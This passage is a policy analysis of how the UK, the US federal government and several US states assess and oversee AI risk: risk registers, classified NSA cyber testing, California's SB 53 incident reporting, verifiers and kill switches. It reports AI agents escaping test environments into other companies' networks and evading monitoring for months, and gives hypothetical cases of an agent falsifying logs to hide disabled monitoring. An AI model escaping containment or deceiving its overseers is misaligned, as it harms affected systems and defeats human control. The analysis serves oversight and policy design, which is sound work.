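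The main treatment of AI is in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 long-term risks. It uses workshops and scenarios of the future rather than probabilities, on the grounds that probabilities work poorly for problems this persistent and interconnected. The AI chapter deals mostly with everyday harms and slow changes, including biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. It also connects AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and notes that frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". It doesn't estimate how much more likely AI makes either kind of attack, or discuss loss of control.

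AI also appears in the register as a factor in other risks. Whenever a department updates an acute risk, it must show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with that risk and make it worse. The 2026 edition added cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water systems and police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) linked these additions to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI.

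An AI system that escapes control would be an acute scenario. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such a scenario. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise that it would. He pointed out that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department had a separate AI risk register that included loss of control. None of the new risks the government announced in July was a loss-of-control scenario.

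### Who has to plan

The classification affects who has to prepare. A minister told Parliament that each acute risk in the national assessment has a lead department accountable for it (Hansard, *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, also use the national assessment to write their own registers and plans. If AI appears only as a factor in a water attack, the department accountable for that risk has to consider AI.

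Governments usually respond to a chronic risk by changing policy. For AI, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists measures including the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models) and a laboratory for AI security research. It also includes advice for businesses on holding a workshop about how several chronic risks might combine. It gives fire services no guidance on what to do if an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, disrupted hospitals in several cities at once.

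The government has since started to plan for such an emergency. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Some had reached real computer systems from test environments. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) announced £115 million for two programs, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are used to handling.

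These plans are hard to reconcile with treating AI only as a chronic risk. The register defines events that may need an emergency response as acute, and the government is now paying for a capability to respond to such an event.

Officials don't try to list every possible disaster, which is reasonable because they plan for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. But the cause sometimes changes the response. After a storm, engineers can restart the grid once they have repaired it. If an AI agent caused the blackout and still had access to the control systems, engineers would have to remove it first, or it might shut the grid down again.

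### Scoring an attack on a water company

The new water scenario can illustrate how an AI-assisted attack would be scored. In the register's version, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software, leaving the company unable to see or control its equipment. A large population loses normal water and wastewater services, and recovery could take several months.

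Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious attempt within two years, a 40% chance that the attackers are skilled enough and a 40% chance that the company's defenses fail. These figures are invented, and the published method doesn't give a formula for combining the three factors, so this example multiplies them, which is the simplest way. The likelihood is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%, which scores 4. If AI tools then doubled the chance that the attackers were skilled enough, the likelihood would rise to 16% and the expected number of deaths would double, but the score would still be 4.

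AI might also increase the damage. An attack on one company that killed 100 people would have a moderate impact. If AI let the same group attack six companies at once, 600 people might die and the impact would be significant. Officials would see that difference only if someone had written a scenario in which six companies are attacked.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that all three new cyberattacks have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths. The scores may be identical because the government assessed the attacks as a group. In the 2025 edition, it grouped sensitive risks to protect secret information and plotted each group at its average. If it still does this, the published score may not be the water attack's own. Averaging can also hide a tail risk. Three attacks with impact scores of 5, 2 and 2 would average 3, and readers would not know that one was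 catastrophic.

Loss of control would be harder to score. If an AI agent working on another task broke into the water company's systems without anyone intending an attack, the method for attacks would not fit, because it starts with a human attacker's intent. The method for accidents relies on data, and there is little of it. The summer's incidents show that agents can break into outside systems, but Narayan reported no deaths, and all the incidents arose in testing or development. He also said that existing security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. Since several minor break-ins happened in one summer, an official could reasonably give another the top likelihood score, but would still have no good basis for estimating the chance of one that cut off a city's water.

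That uncertainty doesn't rule out an entry in the register. The 2026 edition includes a new "digital resilience failure" scenario, based partly on a worldwide computer outage in July 2024. The government put its likelihood anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. Officials could publish an equally wide range for loss of control.

### Criticisms and the government's replies

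One criticism is that the register looks only a few years ahead. When an MP asked how officials had considered climate tipping points, Jarvis replied that the register focuses on acute risks over the next two to five years (*Climate Change*, 2025). The government's main answer is the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which encourages organizations to think 20 years ahead or more. The Government Office for Science has also published five AI scenarios for 2030 (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). They range from slow progress to a takeoff that brings strong growth and "severe risks".

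For AI, even two years may be too long for a single estimate. Narayan cited tests by the AI Security Institute in which the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become about 28 times as long over the two-year period for which officials score an attack. The government now updates its assessments of acute risks continually as evidence changes. But its main public assessment of AI is in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which it describes as a snapshot. It has promised only to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

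Another criticism is that the register considers only plausible scenarios. When COVID-19 arrived, the register's pandemic scenario was based on an influenza-like illness, and it stayed that way until 2023. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from the academy's review of the assessment method, recommends using scenarios to actively explore uncertainty. Since the pandemic, the government has used several varied scenarios for some risks.

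An improbable risk can still fall within the limit. The 2025 edition included an accident to a large passenger ship, with a likelihood below 0.2%. Before scoring, officials leave out the highly unlikely versions of each risk. This works well for ships because a long record of sinkings shows which versions are realistic. For AI, officials have to judge what is plausible with almost no record, and if they drop the severe versions at this stage, nobody will estimate how likely those versions are.

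The register also scores linked risks separately. In 2023, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the government rated cyberattacks on infrastructure as moderate overall but a failure of the national electricity grid as catastrophic, although a cyberattack could cause one. The 2026 edition has a similar gap for water. After further analysis, officials raised the impact of a general loss of drinking water to catastrophic, while the reported score for a cyberattack on water systems is moderate. Both scores could be right if the cyberattack affects one company and the general loss affects a much larger area. But a planner who reads only the cyberattack entry might prepare for too small a disaster.

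Replying for the government in *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that every update encourages policymakers to identify linked and compound risks. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* also has diagrams of how risks affect each other, but an arrow from AI to cyberattacks does not show whether AI makes attacks 10% more likely or ten times as likely.

### The American register

The United States tried to create its own register in 2025. On March 18 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14239* (White House, 2025), which aims to move more responsibility for disaster preparation to state and local governments. The order gave the national security adviser 240 days, until November 13, 2025, to work with the budget director and other agencies on a National Risk Register. According to the White House (2025) fact sheet on the order, the register is meant to "identify, describe, and measure"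 risks to national infrastructure, related systems and their users, to guide spending and planning.

It is unclear whether officials finished the register. In describing it, the White House did not promise to publish it, so a finished version could be secret.

It is also unclear whether the register covers AI. The order's opening section lists cyberattacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as examples of risks but does not mention AI. An AI-assisted attack on a power company would easily fit the register's purpose, while a pathogen made with AI would fit less obviously, because it harms people directly and may leave infrastructure intact.

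Whether AI is included matters more in the United States than it would in Britain, because the same order tells officials to move away from an "all-hazards" approach. Under that approach, which Britain still follows, governments prepare for effects common to many disasters. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) describes the new approach to infrastructure policy as "risk-informed". In principle, money would go first to the most serious risks, and some could pay for protection that general plans might miss, such as ways to cut off an AI agent that has entered a control system.

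But a government can set priorities this way only if it has reasonable estimates of each risk. Manual controls for a county's water pumps give some protection against an AI failure, even one nobody predicted. But a county that has to choose projects from a ranked list may never buy those controls if AI is missing from the list or scored too low. The federal sector assessments of 2024 lacked reasonable estimates for AI, and Homeland Security attributes its delay in fixing the guidance to the review that followed Trump's order.

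## Testing AI models and collecting developers' reports

Governments can also gather evidence about AI risk by testing models or by requiring developers to report the results of their own tests. President Trump ordered a voluntary federal testing program on June 2, 2026, and California's SB 53 has required reports from the largest frontier developers since January of that year. Federal testers can test a model directly, but under the order they measure only its hacking ability, and their methods are secret. California's law covers more kinds of danger, but the state sees little beyond what companies report.

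### What the June order set up

Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the testing work to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications. The three agencies had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring a model. Here the tasks might include finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a copy of a company's network.

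The agencies also had to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". SB 53 sets its threshold by the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can calculate before testing the model. The federal threshold depends on performance, so it can cover a small model that is good at hacking and exclude a very large one that isn't. This suits the purpose better, but it means that whether a model is covered depends on how the testers run the test.

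Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks and a threshold of 60 solved, and a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one try. With one try per task, the model would solve about 10. With ten independent tries, its chance of solving a given task at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so it would solve about 65 tasks and cross the threshold. A well-funded attacker could make far more than ten tries. Testers who allowed only one would underestimate the danger, and outsiders cannot find out how many the government allows.

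One reason to keep the tasks secret is that developers could train their models on the answers if the tasks were public, and the scores would no longer mean much. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the secrecy need not be total.

The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, none of whom can veto the decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a significant institutional choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The NSA is an obvious candidate because it has expert hackers and long practice in handling secrets. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws, and that could affect how openly it reports what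 such a model can do.

### How access works

The order describes three things a developer may do under the voluntary framework:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still fit the framework as the order describes it. They count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If the partners were due to receive a model on September 1, the government could start testing as early as August 2.

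Trusted partners get early access so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that in June only a few companies had the AI systems that were best at finding and exploiting software flaws, and those companies had agreed to restrict their use. Other systems would catch up, some of them without restrictions. The order therefore also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

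The order gives the testers no power to delay a release, even if they find something alarming. The last clause of its section on frontier models rules out reading that section as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws. In June, the government used one of those powers to put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model the same month.

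A developer deciding whether to volunteer will presumably remember the export controls. The order doesn't specify any consequence for staying out, which, as Arnold & Porter noted, leaves agencies room to create incentives. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), at another law firm, warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline could be disadvantaged in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

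### What the agencies built by August

Trump signed the order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). He had reportedly worried that the earlier version, drafted in May, would hold American companies back in competing with Chinese models. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final figure was 30 days.

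The deadline for the tests and the framework was August 1. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the document, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies to go over what Forlini described as the current draft, so it is unclear how final the framework was.

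Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but the public still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. On August 27, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

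The government therefore met its deadline in the sense that a framework existed and several leading developers had accepted it. None of these accounts includes a test result, so they are not evidence that the NSA had designated any model or found any particular danger.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy works badly in a voluntary program because the program has to attract companies, whereas the government can give a secret compulsory rule to every company that must obey it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that firms outside the briefing would not join because they knew too little about the program. Those firms might include the ones whose models most need testing, since a company with weak safeguards has more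 to lose from an inspection.

As with California's infrastructure analysis, some details could safely be public. The White House could publish the list of participating companies, the start date and the rules for handling developers' confidential data without helping anyone cheat on a hacking test.

### What a test of hacking ability leaves out

The June order's benchmark covers only cyber operations, while President Biden's 2023 definition of a dangerous model also covered weapons of mass destruction and evading human control. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall below the June order's threshold, so the framework's access arrangements would not apply to it.

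In practice the gap may be smaller. The best general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, so a model with extensive knowledge of biology will often be good at hacking too. The order's access clause is also wider than its benchmark. It gives the government access to a covered model without limiting what testers may look for, although developers can negotiate conditions on use. The NSA or another agency could test the model on biology during the 30 days, but the order does not require this.

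A harder problem is that a benchmark measures what a model can do when a tester tells it to, whereas the AI agents in the 2026 incidents entered real systems that nobody had told them to enter. Two models could have the same hacking score, yet one might stop at the edge of its test environment while the other continued into somebody else's network. To tell them apart, testers would have to watch the models on other tasks and count how often they entered systems they had not been told to enter.

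Those incidents happened during testing and development, before release. A developer may ask for a federal determination at that stage, but the access period begins at most 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners. If the developer had already been running the model on its own systems for three months, the government would get access after most of the risk from internal use had passed. If a company kept a model for internal use only, the access period might never begin.

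The narrow scope has some advantages, and a government that wanted a working test in 60 days had good reason to begin with hacking. Hacking tests are easy to repeat and fairly easy to mark, because testers can check whether the model got into the target network. Nobody can safely test a pathogen recipe by making the pathogen, so testers have to rely on written questions or harmless substitutes. Advanced hacking ability was also the most immediate danger when Trump signed the order.

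### The September order and the industry accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Press accounts describe a change of vocabulary and no new assessment of risk. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies must use "super intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, but that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in federal law.

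For now, the new term covers whatever the law already defines as AI, which includes simple forecasting programs as well as superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A federal report on "super intelligence in the water sector" could therefore be about software that schedules pumps, and readers would have to check the definition before comparing the report with earlier work. A new statutory definition could have larger effects, because if Congress limited the term to very capable systems, any study that a law required under the old definition might then cover fewer systems.

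The six technology executives at the White House that day, representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, also signed a voluntary accord with Trump. The accord lists more dangers than the June order does (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) during training and deployment. They should watch for risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.

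An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors on the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On paper, the accord covers several things the June order leaves out, including the period before release. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no new regulatory requirement. Because companies don't have to publish the audits or send them to an agency, a false claim of compliance would be hard to detect, and nobody could fine a company for an honest but careless assessment.

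Signatories and officials disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows for its measures to become laws or regulations eventually.

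### Why the administration chose a voluntary system

In the June order, Trump attributed American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. At the September signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

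Another argument for voluntary testing is that it could begin within months, whereas a compulsory system would probably have needed a new statute. Developers may also be more candid with testers who cannot punish them.

Levi and colleagues found that some commentators feared the framework would lead to stricter regulation, while others thought a voluntary system too weak for the threat. Ropes & Gray likewise expected that companies could come to feel obliged to follow review periods and a trusted-partner tier. Both objections could turn out to be right, because the largest developers, which want federal contracts, may come to treat the tests as compulsory, while a smaller developer with no government business may ignore them.

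Britain's testing is also voluntary, but Levi and colleagues judged the AI Security Institute's role to be more institutionalized than the American framework. The institute tests frontier models for safety as well as security risks before release, and ministers have cited its findings in Parliament. A voluntary program can therefore inform the public about risk if the government releases the results.

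### What developers must send to California

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large frontier developers, which the Act defines as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from the internal use of their frontier models. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal for submitting these summaries. The portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, one of the two centers that Governor Newsom assigned to do the infrastructure analysis in 2023.

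Internal use deserves attention because developers run their newest models on their own computers first, often to write code or do research. A model used this way may have access to the company's source code and to the systems that monitor it. If it evaded control, the public might not know it existed.

The Act mostly prevents a company from avoiding the summary by never assessing this risk, even though the word "any" seems to allow it. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that then made no assessment would be violating its own framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The company still decides how thorough the assessment should be.

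Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and tells Cal OES about in writing. The Act does not require Cal OES to approve the schedule. Longer gaps between summaries matter more when models improve faster. At the five-month doubling rate in the British tests, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow by about 50% in three months and more than double in six.

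### Which incidents count

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers.

The Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke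 it.

Some invented events show where the limits fall:

| Event involving a frontier model | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No |
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's network without hiding anything or hurting anyone | Probably no |
| An agent doing internal research falsifies a log so that its developer will not notice it has switched off monitoring | Yes, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
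| A user loses control of an agent running factory equipment, and a worker breaks an arm | Yes |

The case of the agent that enters another company's network is the most important of these, because it resembles incidents that several developers voluntarily disclosed in 2026. SB 53 probably did not require them to report an intrusion that hurt nobody and involved no deception. The theft of model weights is also troubling, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the injury that would make the theft reportable might come months later.

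A legislature has reason to keep such a list short, because Cal OES might receive thousands of trivial reports if developers had to report every time an agent exceeded its instructions. But near misses are the best early evidence about rare disasters, and a definition that usually requires an injury excludes most of them. Lawmakers could have asked for a count of unauthorized intrusions, with details only for the serious ones.

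### Confidentiality and the state's own report

Developers' incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security.

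Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymized, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the governor and the legislature under the general law on agency reports, the same law whose mention lawmakers removed from SB 896. The Assembly's records should therefore at least show that the report was received.

Little about these reports is public so far. Cal OES explains on its portal page how to file but gives no count of reports received, and SB 53 did not require it to publish one in 2026. A developer may have filed four summaries by December without the public knowing.

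The yearly report may add little information. It has to cover incidents but not the quarterly risk summaries, which are likely to be far more numerous. Because the law covers only a few companies, Cal OES may also have to leave out most details to keep them anonymous. If it reported a single case of a model deceiving its developer, readers would want to know whether the model was already on sale, but that fact could identify the company. A report of zero incidents would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that models behaved safely or that their misbehavior fell outside the definition of an incident.

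### What Cal OES can check

Suppose a developer monitors an AI agent on 2,000 internal tasks and finds that it tried to use passwords without permission in 6 of them. In its summary to Cal OES, the developer describes the risk as low. At that rate of 0.3%, if the company runs 100,000 such tasks a month, it should expect about 300 attempts. Cal OES could do that calculation only if the summary included both the rate and the monthly number of tasks, and the Act does not specify what a summary must contain.

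Without the company's help, officials can check whether a summary arrived on time, whether it matches the developer's published safety framework and whether its conclusions changed when a more capable model came into use. They can also compare it with complaints from the public and with competitors' summaries. If four developers report attempts by their models to evade monitoring and a fifth with a similar model reports none, the fifth may have better safeguards or may not have looked for such attempts.

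SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to run an unreleased model, inspect its logs or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The attorney general can sue a large developer over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and could seek documents in the lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit deters lies more than weak testing, because a company can truthfully report that it found no danger even if its test was too weak to detect any.

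The NSA has access to models, at least those that companies volunteer, and Cal OES does not. But Cal OES receives information about internal use that the federal framework may miss. SB 53 lets California share its reports with federal agencies, and the June order lets federal agencies share assessments with developers and researchers. Neither measure requires the two governments to compare what a company told California with what federal testers found in the same model.

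## State orders that ask whether safeguards would work

Within a few days of each other in September 2026, the governors of California, Virginia and Oregon issued orders that assumed AI was dangerous and mainly told officials to work out what to do about it. California's Gavin Newsom and Oregon's Tina Kotek asked whether specific safeguards would work, including a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Virginia's Abigail Spanberger set up a task force to respond to AI risks more broadly. All three governors blamed the federal government for doing too little. The voluntary accord between President Trump and six AI companies came on September 29, after all three orders.

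### The incidents behind the orders

Newsom's order, N-9-26, cites "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". It also cites AI agents that defeated AI companies' security and hacked other companies, sometimes working together and in some cases undetected for months. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026) gives a similar account, based on AI companies' disclosures, and adds that some of the people seeking biological weapons were foreign.

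The attempts to make weapons are evidence that some people want to make them and think AI will help, but not that AI gave anyone a new ability. In the security formula, this is evidence of threat.

The break-ins are better documented. Newsom singled out an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, when he announced his order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes what happened. OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards so that testers could see everything the models could do. The models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

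OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how its released products behave. It is much stronger evidence that isolation can fail at a leading developer, which matters more to a governor asking about safeguards. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it liable for attacks by its agents.

### California's four questions

Newsom gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, which had to consult Cal OES and national experts and report to him by November 16, 2026. The agency had to address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changes to state law, meaning whether each change could be carried out and whether it would help. Newsom did not ask how likely the dangers were or what the changes would cost.

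The first three proposals on his list depend on independent verification organizations, which the state certifies to review AI models and systems for safety risks. SB 813, which Newsom signed that month, created the framework for them. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes minimum standards for whether a model met California's legal requirements and advanced standards for whether it went well beyond them and followed the best current practice. Under that version, a new state commission would have set the standards and chosen the organizations from among qualified AI auditors. N-9-26 instead directs the Government Operations Agency to publish the application requirements by May 1, 2027.

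A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) explains that auditors would enroll with the Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards. Newsom's order sets a deadline of December 1, 2027 for that work.

The order's first proposal would require large frontier developers to accept on-site verifiers, who would carry out periodic audits and evaluations. This would address the main weakness of SB 53's reporting system, which is that Cal OES cannot inspect the models itself. An on-site verifier could, for instance, check that a test environment was properly isolated before a hacking test began.

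The second is to have an independent party verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file. Legislators considered something similar in 2025, a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, but removed it from SB 53, according to another California Assembly analysis. N-9-26 would let a verification organization decide which verification standards were adequate, giving a private body considerable power over how strict the checks are.

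The third proposal is a kill switch that a verification organization would keep testing. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, notes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully. The bill's opponents complained of "technically infeasible requirements".

The last proposal is to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) probably leaves out incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, although its findings state that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

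The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers:

- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter before becoming the White House's first chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who was acting director of the White House science office
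- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of science and technology and advised the US AI Safety Institute

They know far more about governing technology than about running data centers, so they are better suited to answering questions about audits than to judging whether a shutdown would work. Newsom's office said that they would also consult leading technical researchers.

### What the agency recommended

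Newsom released the recommendations on November 18, two days after the deadline. N-9-26 did not require him to publish them. They are easier to publish than the energy infrastructure analysis he ordered in 2023, because a proposal for a new legal duty does not reveal where anyone's defenses are weak.

The table combines the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) with the longer list in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

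| Proposal in the September order | Recommendation in November |
|---|---|
| Verifiers on site at large frontier developers | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, by verifiers the state licenses |
| Independent checks of safety documents | Baseline standards that the state sets for all AI companies |
| A kill switch that a verifier keeps testing | Developers of large systems must show they can shut models down; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
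| A wider definition of reportable incidents | Wider reporting, and 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents |

The new reporting deadline would be shorter than New York's 72 hours. The larger change is that the November recommendations would have the state set a baseline for standards, whereas the September order would have let a verification organization judge which standards were adequate.

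The advisers had reason to worry about verifiers' independence. At a California Senate hearing in October, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The state could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that no company can choose a lenient one.

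Some recommendations go beyond Newsom's four proposals. The state would get the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and contractors and former employees would get whistleblower protection.

Newsom had asked about effectiveness, but his summary lists powers and duties, with no figure for how reliably a shutdown would work or how many past incidents a verifier would have caught.

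The recommendations need legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly on it. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. On December 7, the first day legislators could propose new bills, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the Assure Act. The bill takes up the on-site proposal and would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

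### Would a kill switch work?

How hard it is to shut a model down depends on where it is running. If every copy is on the developer's own servers, the developer can stop the programs and cancel any passwords they were using. If customers run the model through a cloud company, the developer may need that company's help. If a person or an AI agent has copied the weights to a computer the developer doesn't control, the developer can't shut that copy down.

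The federal export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 partly tested whether a government can get a model withdrawn. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A company can evidently withdraw a model when the government insists, but this is little evidence that it could withdraw one that resists or has spread beyond its developer's servers.

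A switch is also useless until somebody notices the problem. Suppose an escaped agent does $1 million of damage a day, nobody notices for 60 days, and engineers then need a day to stop it. The total damage is $61 million. A switch that works within a minute would prevent about $1 million of it, less than 2%. Better monitoring that caught the agent after 10 days would prevent $50 million, or 82%, even with the slow shutdown. A fast switch matters much more if the agent does most of its damage within an hour and the damage is obvious. But Newsom's order mentions agents that went undetected for months, and in those cases improving monitoring seems more useful than speeding up shutdown.

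Someone must also decide when to use the switch. The state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on an AI risk management blog, objects that such proposals assume officials can recognize an imminent catastrophe. It argues for first settling what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who could order it and whether anyone had tested the procedure. This seems right, because without an agreed trigger an official might wait too long for certainty, or might respond to a false alarm by shutting down a service that hospitals depend on.

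### Oregon's purchasing rules

Kotek's Executive Order 26-26, which she issued on September 23, is narrower. It covers frontier models that the state government uses, according to *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies* (Porter, 2026). The state's chief information officer must develop criteria for an adequate third-party safety review, and the state must study whether a kill-switch requirement for frontier models is viable.

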